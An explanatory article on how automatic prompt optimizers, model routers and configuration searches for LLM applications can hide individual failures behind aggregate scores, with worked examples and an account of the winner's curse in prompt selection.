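# How automatic model and prompt selection can hide failures from LLM developers

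## What do these tools choose, and what does the developer see?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM application is ordinary software that calls such a model to do part of its work, such as drafting answers for a help desk. The developers of these applications rarely train their own models. They pay for access to someone else's model and mainly control how they call it.

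An application's configuration is the set of choices that govern its calls to a model. It includes the model, the prompt (the written instruction sent with each request) and several numerical settings. Many prompts also contain worked examples, which are sample inputs with the right answers attached. Among the numerical settings, temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word, top-p excludes unlikely words, and a frequency penalty discourages repetition. *COMPAS* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that write code, expresses a configuration as c = (m, t, d), for model, prompt and "decoding settings". An application that calls a model in several stages has more to set. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram, 2026) studies an application that matches the columns of one database to the columns of another, and its configurations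 also specify how many candidate columns to keep and whether to make a second call to verify the answer.

Imagine an insurer that wants an LLM to sort customer messages into five queues: new claims, open claims, billing, cancellations and complaints. Its staff have labelled 50 old messages with the right queue. A developer loads the 50 messages into a tool and asks for the configuration that sorts them best.

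Doing the same job by hand is slow, partly because there are so many combinations to test. Ten prompts, two models and ten values for each of three settings make 20,000 combinations, and trying each one on 50 messages takes a million calls. Gong and colleagues, who tune separately for three groups of tasks, count 60,000 candidates, which would take more than 20 days to test at 30 seconds each. A developer also can't safely make the choices one at a time. On 880 programming problems, the best prompt alone solved 64.3% and the best settings alone solved 64.9%, but the best combination solved 72.2%. The same change of prompt and settings raised an older DeepSeek model's score from 76.3% to 77.2% but lowered its successor's from 74.0% to 72.1%.

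Fixing one failure can also cause others. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent, an LLM application that acts through other software, that approves business travel. It approves a $4,800 trip without the required sign-off. The developer adds a rule about cost, which fixes that case, but emergency trips that used to go through are now all sent to a manager. New wording fixes the emergency trips but breaks two other cases. A team with several agents and several models has to deal with this problem across all of them at once. Using several models is common. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on usage data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, reports that over 70% of organizations use three or more.

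### Before release and at run time

Some tools search for one good configuration before the application goes live. The best-known kind is the prompt optimizer, which proposes prompts by a method that varies between tools, scores them on examples and returns the best scorer. Other products search more widely. Comet's *Parameter Optimizer* looks for the best temperature and top-p and can include the model in the search. Agent Optimizer, a preview product from Microsoft, rewrites an agent's instructions and tool descriptions and can try several models in the same run. Agent Bricks, from the data company Databricks, is among the most automated. As Microsoft describes the version on its cloud, the customer states a problem and points to some data. Agent Bricks then tries various models, trains them further on that data, evaluates the results and offers a "one-button optimized deployment".

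A router works later, while the application is running. For each request, it picks a model from a model pool, the set of models it can choose from. The insurer's router might send a one-line billing question to a cheap model and a long, complicated letter about water damage to an expensive one. Routers choose per request because requests differ. Gong and colleagues found no single configuration that beat the default's 54.1% across all their problems, but picking the best configuration for each level of difficulty reached 62.4%. Their system combines both approaches by searching in advance for a configuration for each group of tasks, then simply looking it up when a task arrives.

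Such tools can produce real gains. Kirlik and colleagues properly tested their tuned configurations on groups of tasks kept out of the tuning. One configuration matched the default's accuracy at 32% lower cost, and another gained 2.9 percentage points at 18% higher cost. Gong and colleagues' system solved 52.8% of 175 programming problems newer than any used in the search, against 45.9% for the best rival method, and cut the bill from $36.57 to $4.92. The 52.8% relied on official difficulty labels, which an insurer's mail does not have. When a trained predictor guessed the difficulty instead, the system solved 49.7%, still more than the rival.

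Routers also save developers some infrastructure work. Microsoft lists a single point of access, shorter average waiting times and automatic failover among the reasons to use its model router. Sometimes routers openly trade performance for lower cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the company's router had a success rate ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, the software writer Eisele (2026) welcomes the convenience but points out that repeatedly correcting a cheaper model's work can cancel out the saving and take up the user's time.

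None of this shows where the remaining errors are. After it was tuned for accuracy, the pipeline Kirlik and colleagues studied still gave a wrong first answer for about one column in five, and no numerical setting changed that.

### What the developer hands over and gets back

Datadog's *Prompt Optimization*, the manual for a prompt optimizer that the company sells, gives an unusually clear account of the exchange between developer and tool. The insurer's developer supplies the 50 messages with their correct queues, a starting prompt, and the code that sends a message to the model and returns its answer. The developer also writes the metric, the rule that turns a set of outputs into one number. The simplest metric for the insurer is accuracy, the share of messages sent to the right queue. Finally, the developer sets a limit on the number of rounds (five by default) and, optionally, a stopping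 condition such as "accuracy of at least 95%".

In each round, the tool runs the application on the messages, computes the score and passes the results to a second LLM, which writes a new prompt. The second LLM receives only one example output, picked at random, for each category of result that the developer has defined. If the categories are just "correct" and "incorrect", it receives only one of the misfiled messages. A developer who already suspects a particular kind of error can give it its own category.

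When the rounds are over, the developer receives the best prompt, its score, the number of the round that produced it and a link to the full record of that run. The developer can also see every earlier prompt with its score and results, though a hurried reader will take away only the best prompt's score.

How much the number means depends on which messages produced it. The selection set consists of the examples whose scores decide which configuration the tool keeps; many tools call it the validation or development set. A held-out set consists of examples that nobody used either to propose a configuration or to choose one. Datadog offers to divide a dataset accordingly, in proportions of 60, 20 and 20, but leaves the division off by default. For the insurer the two arrangements look like this:

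| What the messages are for | Datadog's name | Default | With splitting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting better prompts | Train | all 50 | 30 |
| Choosing the winning prompt | Validation | all 50 | 10 |
| Checking the winner afterwards | Test | none | 10 |

By default, Datadog uses the same 50 messages to guide the rewriting and to evaluate the result, and it leaves the test score field empty. Datadog warns that a prompt can then do well on those messages and poorly on new ones. GEPA, an optimizer in DSPy, an open-source library for building LLM programs, also reuses the training examples for selection unless the developer provides others, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*.

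Splitting a small set of examples leaves few for testing. With ten messages in the test set, a single misfiled message changes accuracy by ten points. Datadog recommends 50 to 100 varied records, covering both typical and unusual cases, and at least 50 before anyone turns splitting on, so the insurer barely has enough. DSPy suggests that 30 examples can already be quite valuable but recommends at least 300, with 80% of them used for validation. Databricks' *Use Agent Bricks* requires at least 100 inputs before its tool for custom text tasks will optimize anything, which is more than the insurer has.

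### Which configuration, why that one, and how it fails

Suppose the insurer's first prompt sorts 41 of the 50 messages correctly and the winning prompt sorts 46. The developer sees accuracy rise from 82% to 92%, but four messages are still in the wrong queue. These errors may be unrelated, or they may belong to one failure mode, a recurring kind of wrong output with a trigger that someone could describe. For example, messages that both report damage and threaten to leave may end up under cancellations, so nobody opens those customers' claims. The score is 92% in either case, so the developer has to open the record and read the four messages to tell which it is.

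Reading helps only if the failure occurs among the 50. If 2% of the messages in the insurer's mail cause it, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none of them. For a test set of ten, the chance is about 82%.

A developer may therefore not know which configuration handled a request, why the tool chose it, or how it fails, and knowing one of these does not reveal the others. Microsoft's model router names the model behind every answer in a field of the response, so when the insurer finds a misfiled claim, its developer can look up which model misfiled it. This is useful, especially because the pool of models can change. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an update that added and removed models for customers on the default setup without any action on their part. But Microsoft's description of the response mentions no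 reason for the individual choice, and a model's name does not show whether its answer was right.

Some of these tools show the developer more than a score. When a tool searches for a prompt before release, the developer can read the winning prompt. Some tools also partly explain the choice, as Comet's optimizer does by reporting how much each setting mattered. Databricks lets the developer click on a single request and see whether the output passed each criterion, with a rationale for each verdict. These assessments come from a judge model, an LLM that grades another model's outputs.

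Microsoft's guide to Agent Optimizer includes a sample results table in which a star marks the recommended candidate. That candidate has a composite score of 0.80, against 0.76 for the original agent. Microsoft treats gains under 0.03 as noise and gains from 0.03 to 0.10 as worth deploying, so this gain of 0.04 qualifies. But the share of evaluation scores that reach the pass mark falls from 83% to 80%. A sample table isn't evidence about real agents, and this one doesn't hide the drop, since it shows both measures and links each row to its evaluation. However, the star is based on the composite score alone, and a developer can then deploy the starred candidate with a single command.

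Microsoft's engineers report that they have seen proposed fixes pass the evaluation but cause regressions on inputs outside it, so they want a developer to review each fix before it ships.

The claim being tested is that these tools hide failures from developers, meaning that they leave failures unreported, whether or not anyone intends it. Any accuracy score does this to some extent, since a score of 92% doesn't describe the other 8% of cases. The claim worth testing is therefore that a developer who lets software choose the model and prompt ends up knowing less about the application's failures, or having more unwarranted trust in it, than one who chooses by hand using the same 50 messages. A developer choosing by hand reads at least some outputs, but can also fix one case and break two others without noticing. Neither developer learns how the application handles a kind of message that is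 missing from the 50.

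## How does an automatic prompt search pick its winner?

To choose between two prompts, a prompt optimizer has to run both on the selection set and mark each answer right or wrong. The software therefore has a temporary record of which messages each prompt misfiles, which is what the insurer's developer would like to know. Whether the developer sees that record depends on how the search uses the marks and on a few settings that are easy to leave at their defaults.

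### The objective and the loop

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, write the aim of a prompt search as a formula. For a configuration c and n examples, it comes to this:

c* = arg max over c of (1/n) Σᵢ μ(c(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example input, yᵢ is its right answer, c(xᵢ) is the application's output, and μ is the metric. "Arg max" means the configuration with the largest average. For the insurer, μ is 1 when the application sends a message to the right queue and 0 otherwise, so the average is accuracy.

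*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the average score over all the tasks an application might receive, which is the average a developer wants. A search can only calculate the average over the examples it has, and the winner's score on those tends to be higher than its average over all tasks.

Nobody can solve the formula directly, because a prompt can be any string of text, developers who rent a model can't look inside it to work out which change of wording would help, and in an application with several stages the metric may grade only the final answer. So the tools use trial and error, in rounds like those of Datadog's optimizer. In the general loop that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe, the optimizer scores each configuration on a batch of examples and uses the score to guide the next proposal. Optimizers differ mainly in the information given to the proposing model and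 in how they choose which candidates to keep after each round.

### What four optimizers do with a wrong answer

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that uses a model to improve on a list of past prompts. At each step, OPRO shows the model the 20 best prompts so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three example problems picked at random. It then asks for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. OPRO makes this request eight times per step, scores the new prompts and updates the list, by default for 200 steps. In one run on school maths problems, the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", had an accuracy of 60.5%. OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which reached 78.2%, at step 6, but didn't find "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which reached 80.2%,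 until step 107.

The list shows a prompt's score, such as 63, but not which problems it got wrong. The proposing model has to infer the reason for the score from the prompt's wording, which is unreliable because similar prompts can score very differently. With one model, "Let's think step by step" solved 71.8% of the test problems and "Let's solve the problem together" solved 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, solved only 49.4%.

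Other optimizers pass on a description of what went wrong. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) have one model criticize an answer, explain how the prompt should change, and then rewrite the prompt. They call the criticism a textual gradient, after the numerical gradients used to train neural networks, though it may not behave like one. In their experiments with prompts, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and the stronger GPT-4o criticized the answers, three examples at a time for 12 rounds. After each round, they scored the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if it beat the previous one. On an object-counting task, test accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, and the final one also told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total.

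For the insurer, the criticism might be that the prompt has no rule for customers who report damage and also threaten to leave. This is a plain-English description of a failure that a developer would want to know about. But if the resulting edit fixes the output for two messages and breaks it for three others, the validation score falls and TextGrad goes back to the old prompt. The winning prompt then contains nothing about the problem that the criticism identified.

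MIPROv2, an optimizer in DSPy, writes candidate prompts first and then searches among them. As DSPy describes it, the tool runs the application on random training examples and keeps the ones it answers correctly as worked examples. A model then drafts several instructions from summaries of the data and the program's code, the worked examples, and a random tip such as "be concise". MIPROv2 looks for the best combination of instructions and worked examples by Bayesian optimization, which means it builds a statistical model of how well each combination is likely to score, tries a promising one, and updates the statistical model with the result. To save calls, it tries each combination on only 35 validation examples by default. At regular intervals it takes the combination with the best average and runs it on the whole validation set. The combination with the best full score wins. If the developer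 supplies no validation set, MIPROv2 makes one from 80% of the training examples, according to an older edition of DSPy's documentation, which would be 40 of the insurer's 50 messages.

The worked examples lean towards easy cases, because the first step discards any message that the application misfiles. Such a message can get in only among the few labelled examples that MIPROv2 adds straight from the training set. Once the search has started, it can only recombine a fixed set of proposals, as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge, so a failed trial never leads to a better-worded instruction.

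This matters for tasks with rules like the insurer's. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues made a version of a question-answering test in which the answer's required format depends on whether it is a person, a date or a place. With a small model from 2024, the untuned program scored 6 out of 100 on the test set. Choosing only worked examples raised the score to 10.4, choosing only instructions raised it to 14.6, and choosing both raised it to 23.3. Even then, the search started from a prompt that stated the rules, because the optimizers couldn't infer all of them from the data.

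GEPA also works from failures, but it keeps several prompts in play. It begins by scoring the developer's own prompt on every example in the selection set. As Agrawal and colleagues set it out, each round then has five steps:

1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from its pool of candidates.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training examples (three by default in DSPy) and collects the outputs, the scores and any written feedback.
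3. A second LLM, the reflection model, reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and drops it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. *AdaGEPA* (2026), a variant, does the same.

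What the reflection model can learn depends on the developer's metric. If the metric returns only a number, DSPy gives the model just a stock sentence containing the score. The insurer's developer would do better to have the metric return a line such as "This was filed under cancellations but belongs under new claims."

The budget also limits what GEPA can learn. For a program with one prompt and 50 selection messages, the smallest preset allows about 580 runs of the application, according to the formula in DSPy's source code. Scoring the first prompt uses 50 runs. Each round uses six more, plus another 50 if the rewrite passes the test in step 4. GEPA takes the training messages three at a time in shuffled order, so it needs 17 rounds to use all 50 of them. If more than about half of the rewrites pass, the budget runs out first, and the reflection model never receives some of the training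 messages.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average test score was 53.0 without optimization, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. These scores are from held-out data, but GEPA's own developers reported them.

### One round with three prompts

Suppose the insurer's developer has turned on splitting, so the search uses ten messages to pick the winner. The pool contains the starting prompt (A) and two rewrites (B and C).

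| Message | Right queue | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks why the premium went up | Billing | right | right | right |
| 2. Paid the same bill twice | Billing | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3. Reports a burst pipe | New claims | right | right | right |
| 4. Reports a stolen bicycle | New claims | right | right | right |
| 5. Asks when the assessor will come | Open claims | right | right | right |
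| 6. Sends a missing receipt | Open claims | right | right | wrong |
| 7. Has sold the car | Cancellations | right | right | right |
| 8. Waited an hour on the phone | Complaints | right | right | wrong |
| 9. Reports hail damage, threatens to leave | New claims | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10. Reports a flooded cellar, threatens to leave | New claims | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Average** | | **70%** | **80%** | **70%** |

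B wins because the objective uses only the bottom row. A and C tie at 70 in that row, although message 2 is the only error they share. The row also doesn't show that C avoids both of B's errors. A developer who sees only the three scores will probably ship B, while one who sees the whole table might first add C's rule about customers who threaten to leave.

The plain average also gives a lost claim and a misplaced receipt the same weight. B makes two errors and C makes three. If losing a claim costs the insurer more than one and a half times as much as any of C's errors, C is the better prompt as it stands. A developer can weight the errors differently in the metric, but only after noticing that they differ.

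GEPA does use the individual marks, but only to decide which prompt to rewrite next. For each message, it finds the candidates with the best result. B is best or tied for best on eight messages, and C on seven. GEPA rules out A because B does at least as well on every message and better on message 2. It then picks between B and C at random, in proportion to these counts, so B has an 8 in 15 chance and C has a 7 in 15 chance. An optimizer that always rewrites the top scorer would start from B and ignore C.

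This variety led to higher test scores on average. Agrawal and colleagues tested both ways of picking a parent on four tasks with a small open model, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. GEPA's own rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, and always rewriting the top scorer raised it by 6.1. The 6.1-point average hides a loss on one task, a test of following instructions, where always rewriting the top scorer lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

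*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how agents improve, calls the candidates that this kind of selection can preserve "task specialists". C is one, but its success on messages 9 and 10 doesn't count when GEPA chooses the winner. In DSPy's words, "The frontier is for exploration; the aggregate is for selection", where the frontier is the set of candidates that do best on at least one example. GEPA can also merge two successful candidates by taking the prompt for one stage from each, but it can't do this for the insurer's application, which has only one stage.

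### Searching over models and settings

The same loop works when the candidates differ in more than their prompts. In one test in *Beneath the Surface*, GEPA could revise a whole agent, and the winner included changes to the code the agent uses to run commands.

When an application has several steps, each step can use a different model, so ten models and six steps allow a million assignments. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMSelector, which avoids testing them all. It starts with a random assignment and goes through the steps in turn. For each training question, it tries every model at the current step. Another LLM, the diagnoser, reads the inputs and outputs of each step along with the correct final answer, and judges how well the current step was done. LLMSelector records the best model for each question, then adopts the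 assignment that is best for the most questions. It stops when a full pass through the steps changes nothing or when the budget runs out.

The diagnoser is there because a final score can hide progress on individual steps. Chen and colleagues designed a task in which an application has to find one entry in a long table and then solve the sum in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the sum wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could do the sum but often picked the wrong entry. The best single model scored 30%. LLMSelector assigned Claude to the first step and Gemini to the second, and scored 100%. A simpler search, guided only by the final score, got stuck with GPT-4o mini at both steps. Switching the first step to Claude improved that step, but the final answers were still wrong, so the score didn't change.

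LLMSelector beat the best single model by 5 to 9 points on four existing benchmarks, measured on questions outside the training half. Nobody had designed the steps in these benchmarks to suit different models. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, LLMSelector finds the best assignment of models to steps for the training questions. One assumption is that a better model at one step never makes another step worse, which they admit isn't always true.

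Like an average, LLMSelector's final vote can hide a minority of cases where another assignment works better. Suppose one assignment is best for 46 of the insurer's messages, and another is best for the four in which customers report damage and threaten to leave. The first wins the vote, and developers can't tell from the returned assignment that the second was better for those four.

An automatic search can also choose numerical settings. Kirlik and colleagues' search treated the number of candidate columns to keep, a form of retrieval depth, as part of the configuration. If that number is too low, the right column may be dropped before the model makes its choice.

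Opsahl-Ong and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to the settings of the model that writes the prompts, including its temperature and whether it receives a summary of the data. Their method also estimates how much each setting matters. The data summary mattered a lot on a set of logic puzzles but very little on two tasks that involve looking up documents. Such estimates help explain changes in the average score, but they don't identify which examples a setting helps or harms.

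### What the optimizer saves

A developer who later wants a table like the one above may find that the tool never produced the marks, that it discarded them, or that it saved them in a log nobody has opened. Datadog's optimizer keeps the results of every round. In DSPy, whether the marks are produced and kept depends on the optimizer and its settings.

GEPA picks parents using every pooled candidate's score on every selection example. But DSPy's code attaches these scores to the finished program only if the developer sets the track_stats option to true, and the default is false. The log folder and the connections to outside tracking tools are also off by default. With these defaults, the developer is left with only the winning program and the screen output, which includes each prompt GEPA proposed.

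With track_stats on, the developer gets every candidate in the pool, along with its parents and its score on each example, but not its outputs. A separate option stores outputs, but only the best ones for each example. For message 9, it stores C's correct answer but not the wrong answer from B, the prompt that will go live. To read B's mistakes, the developer can run B on the ten messages again, which takes only ten calls.

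For GEPA as DSPy runs it, the position is as follows:

| Information | By default | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The winning prompt | returned | nothing to do |
| Other prompts in the pool | on screen during the run | turn on track_stats |
| Their marks on each selection example | calculated, then discarded | turn on track_stats |
| The winner's wrong answers | discarded | run the winner again, or log every response |
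| Selection-set marks for prompts that failed the small-batch test | never calculated | run those prompts separately |

The defaults are specific to DSPy's version of GEPA. When a developer uses GEPA without DSPy, it returns a separate results object and stores the best outputs by default.

The documentation for MIPROv2 is harder to reconcile. DSPy turns on track_stats by default for this optimizer, and an introduction to DSPy mentions extracting the top five candidate programs after a run, so at least some candidates must be kept. But MLflow's *DSPy Optimizer Autologging*, the guide to a tool for recording experiments, says that the parameters and scores of individual trials "are not saved". Both could be right if the results are held in memory but never written to disk, since MIPROv2 has no log folder by default. MIPROv2 also turns off the table of individual results that DSPy's evaluator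 can display, so a missing table doesn't mean that DSPy has kept nothing.

MLflow can record most of the missing information. Three of its options, all off by default, make it store each intermediate prompt with its score and a trace of the model's responses, including the wrong ones. DSPy's tutorial suggests leaving out the traces for large datasets to avoid memory problems.

GEPA's tracking, when switched on, includes a simpler warning sign. It plots the best average score of any single prompt so far, and the average score from using the best prompt for each example. In the insurer's round, these are 80% and 100%. The gap means that at least one other prompt in the pool already handles each message that the winner gets wrong.

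## Why does the winning score promise too much?

A prompt's score on the selection set depends both on how good the prompt is and on which messages are in the set. Picking the highest score therefore favours prompts that happen to suit those messages, as well as good prompts. This makes the winner's score too high on average, even when every mark is correct. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. The insurer's winning prompt will probably misfile a larger share of next month's mail than it did of the selection set.

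### Sixteen equally good prompts

Suppose the insurer's developer has 16 prompts, and each of them would sort exactly 80% of the company's mail correctly. The developer tests each prompt on its own random sample of 50 messages. A prompt gets 40 right on average, but some samples are easier than others. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

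√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points.

Any one prompt has a 4.8% chance of getting 45 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the 16 does is 1 − 0.952¹⁶, or about 55%. We can estimate the highest score by treating the 16 scores as random draws from a bell curve. The highest of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard errors above the centre, so the highest score should be about 80 + 1.77 × 5.7 ≈ 90%. (An exact calculation gives 89.4%.) The developer would then expect one message in ten to go to the wrong queue, when the real figure is one in five.

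The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts. The best of four would score about 86% on average, and the best of 100 about 94%. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of messages, so with 200 messages per prompt the best of 16 would score about 85%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the bias for real prompts on three classification tasks and reports both patterns. On one task, with 100 prompts and 100 test items, the winner's score was 8.8 points too high.

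A developer who wrote the 16 prompts by hand and tested them the same way would face the same bias. An optimizer just makes it easy to try many more.

### Scoring every prompt on the same messages

Optimizers usually score their candidates on the same examples, which tends to reduce the bias. If the 50 messages happen to be easy, all 16 scores go up together, which doesn't help any one prompt win. Only the messages that some prompts get right and others get wrong affect the ranking.

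If the 16 prompts made unrelated errors, any two would differ in whether they were marked right or wrong on about 16 of the 50 messages, and the best would score about 90% on average. But prompts in a search are often rewrites of one another. If any two differ on only four messages, the best should score about 85%. If all 16 make the same errors, picking the best adds no bias. Every score can still be too high or too low because the messages happen to be easy or hard, but that error averages out over many sets of messages.

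Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how sharing test questions between configurations affects the winner's score. They ran one small model in eight configurations, varying the temperature, the worked examples and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Using 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they simulated two ways of using 64 questions. On average, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered its own eight. Much of that difference arises because a score from eight questions is noisier than a score from 64.

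When the configurations were tested on shared questions, the winner's true accuracy was only 0.4 points below that of the best one available. A developer can therefore choose a good prompt even when its winning score is misleading.

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved that the bias never exceeds c√V, where V is the sum of the squared standard errors of all M candidates. The constant c is √((M − 1)/(2M)) when each candidate has its own examples. When the candidates share examples, c is (M − 1)/M, provided that no two candidates' errors are negatively correlated. For the 16 prompts with separate samples, the limit is 15.5 points, compared with the 10 estimated above. Because the proof doesn't assume a bell curve, the limit is loose, especially for shared examples. In the MMLU-Pro test, the limit was 14.9 points and the actual bias was 3.1.

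Real pools of prompts can be repetitive. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and prompts written by an LLM added less variety than handwritten ones. A correction that treated every prompt as independent overshot so much that it was worse than no correction. A developer therefore can't estimate the bias just by counting the prompts a tool has tried.

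### How much of a measured gain is real?

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that isn't. They study a loop in which an LLM writes several new versions of the current prompt. The loop scores these rewrites on the selection set, and the best one replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. On average, the best rewrite's measured gain over the current prompt exceeds its real gain by

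(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c].

The symbols have these meanings:

- s, which enters through σ and h², is the true spread: the standard deviation of the rewrites' real gains.
- e, which enters through σ, is the noise: the standard deviation of the measurement error that is specific to each rewrite.
- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the measured gains.
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences in quality.
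- κ is the average height of the best of K draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. K is the number of rewrites. For four rewrites κ is 1.03, and for 16 it is 1.77.
- c is the error that all the rewrites share, because the loop compares them with the same current prompt on the same examples. E[c] is its average, which is zero if the selection set is fresh.

On average, the winner's measured score is σκ above the mean of all the rewrites. A fraction h² of that advantage is real, and the rest is luck.

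If four rewrites have a true spread of 2 points and the noise is 5 points, then σ is √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.4, and the winner's measured advantage over the average rewrite is about 5.5 points. Only 4/29 of that advantage, or 14%, is real, which is about 0.8 points. In the extreme case of the 16 equally good prompts, the true spread is zero, so none of the winner's advantage is real.

The insurer could easily have noise of 5 points. It arises with 50 messages if any two rewrites have different marks on about a quarter of them. Quadrupling the number of messages halves the noise:

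| Messages | Noise | Measured advantage | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 points | 5.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 800 | 1.25 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

With more messages, the winner looks less impressive but is actually better, because luck has less influence on the choice.

The best of several rewrites can still be worse than the current prompt. If the four rewrites are on average 3 points worse than the current prompt, the winner in the first row will appear to be about 2.5 points better when it's really about 2.2 points worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

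Keeping only rewrites that appear to improve the score adds to the bias. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the noise is again 5 points. The rewrite has about a 16% chance of looking better, and when it does, its measured gain is 7.6 points too high on average.

The formula assumes bell curves and a fresh selection set for each decision, but most tools use the same set throughout. Once a prompt has won partly by luck, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score, which can make the loop less likely to accept them. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". With 16 selection items, the model behind the formula predicted that rewrites accepted in the first round would overstate their gains by an average of 9.0 points. The actual average was 9.1, though the prediction was several points off for individual tasks. For rewrites accepted against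 a prompt that had already won a round, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the actual figure was 5.2.

Drawing new examples for every round may not help. In a small test by Hu and Tang, a loop that did so accepted twice as many rewrites as one that reused the same set, but its final prompts gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the reused set. They ran each version only three times, so this is weak evidence.

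### The preregistered study

For their main study, Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, rewrote their own prompts for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop ran for 20 rounds with four rewrites per round, and Hu and Tang repeated each setup eight times.

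The rewriting model received its examples of failures from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang then tested the final prompts on 600 held-out items. The difference between a configuration's score on the selection set and its held-out accuracy is its inflation. The table gives average inflation and real gains, in points, for loops that kept any rewrite with a higher score:

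| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The winning score was inflated by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. This drop was statistically significant in three of the four setups and not quite significant on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

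Banking77 is the task most like the insurer's. With 16 items in the selection set, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run, while held-out accuracy didn't improve. A developer who saw only the selection score would have believed that the loop had fixed many errors.

Using a stronger model to write the prompts didn't stop the winning score from being inflated. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote prompts for the smallest model, real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but inflation with 16 items was still 22 points.

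Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none reliably improved whole runs. One was a significance test, one discounted each gain according to the results of earlier pilot runs, and one picked a winner on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, runs with the discounting rule ended 2.1 points below those that accepted any higher-scoring rewrite, and runs with the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points below, though both differences could be chance. On TREC, the significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted only three rewrites in those 16 runs, so it also rejected most of the real improvements.

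On isolated decisions with fresh examples, the discounting rule's choices were 0.8 points better on average than those made by accepting any candidate that scored higher. That benefit disappeared when the loop reused its examples over many rounds.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Early prompt optimizers did little to account for this bias during the search. OPRO, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, had no separate validation set by default, so it used the same examples to guide the search and rank the prompts. GEPA and MIPROv2 can choose the winner on a separate validation set, but picking the highest score there inflates that score too.

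Hu and Tang ran both optimizers with Qwen3.5-4B as the model doing the task and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. They repeated each setup five times and checked the results on 600 held-out items. They compared gains here, because the starting prompt's score can also be far off. On sets of 16 TREC questions, it was anywhere from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out examples. In the table below, it's the difference between the reported and real gains, which are in points:

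| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
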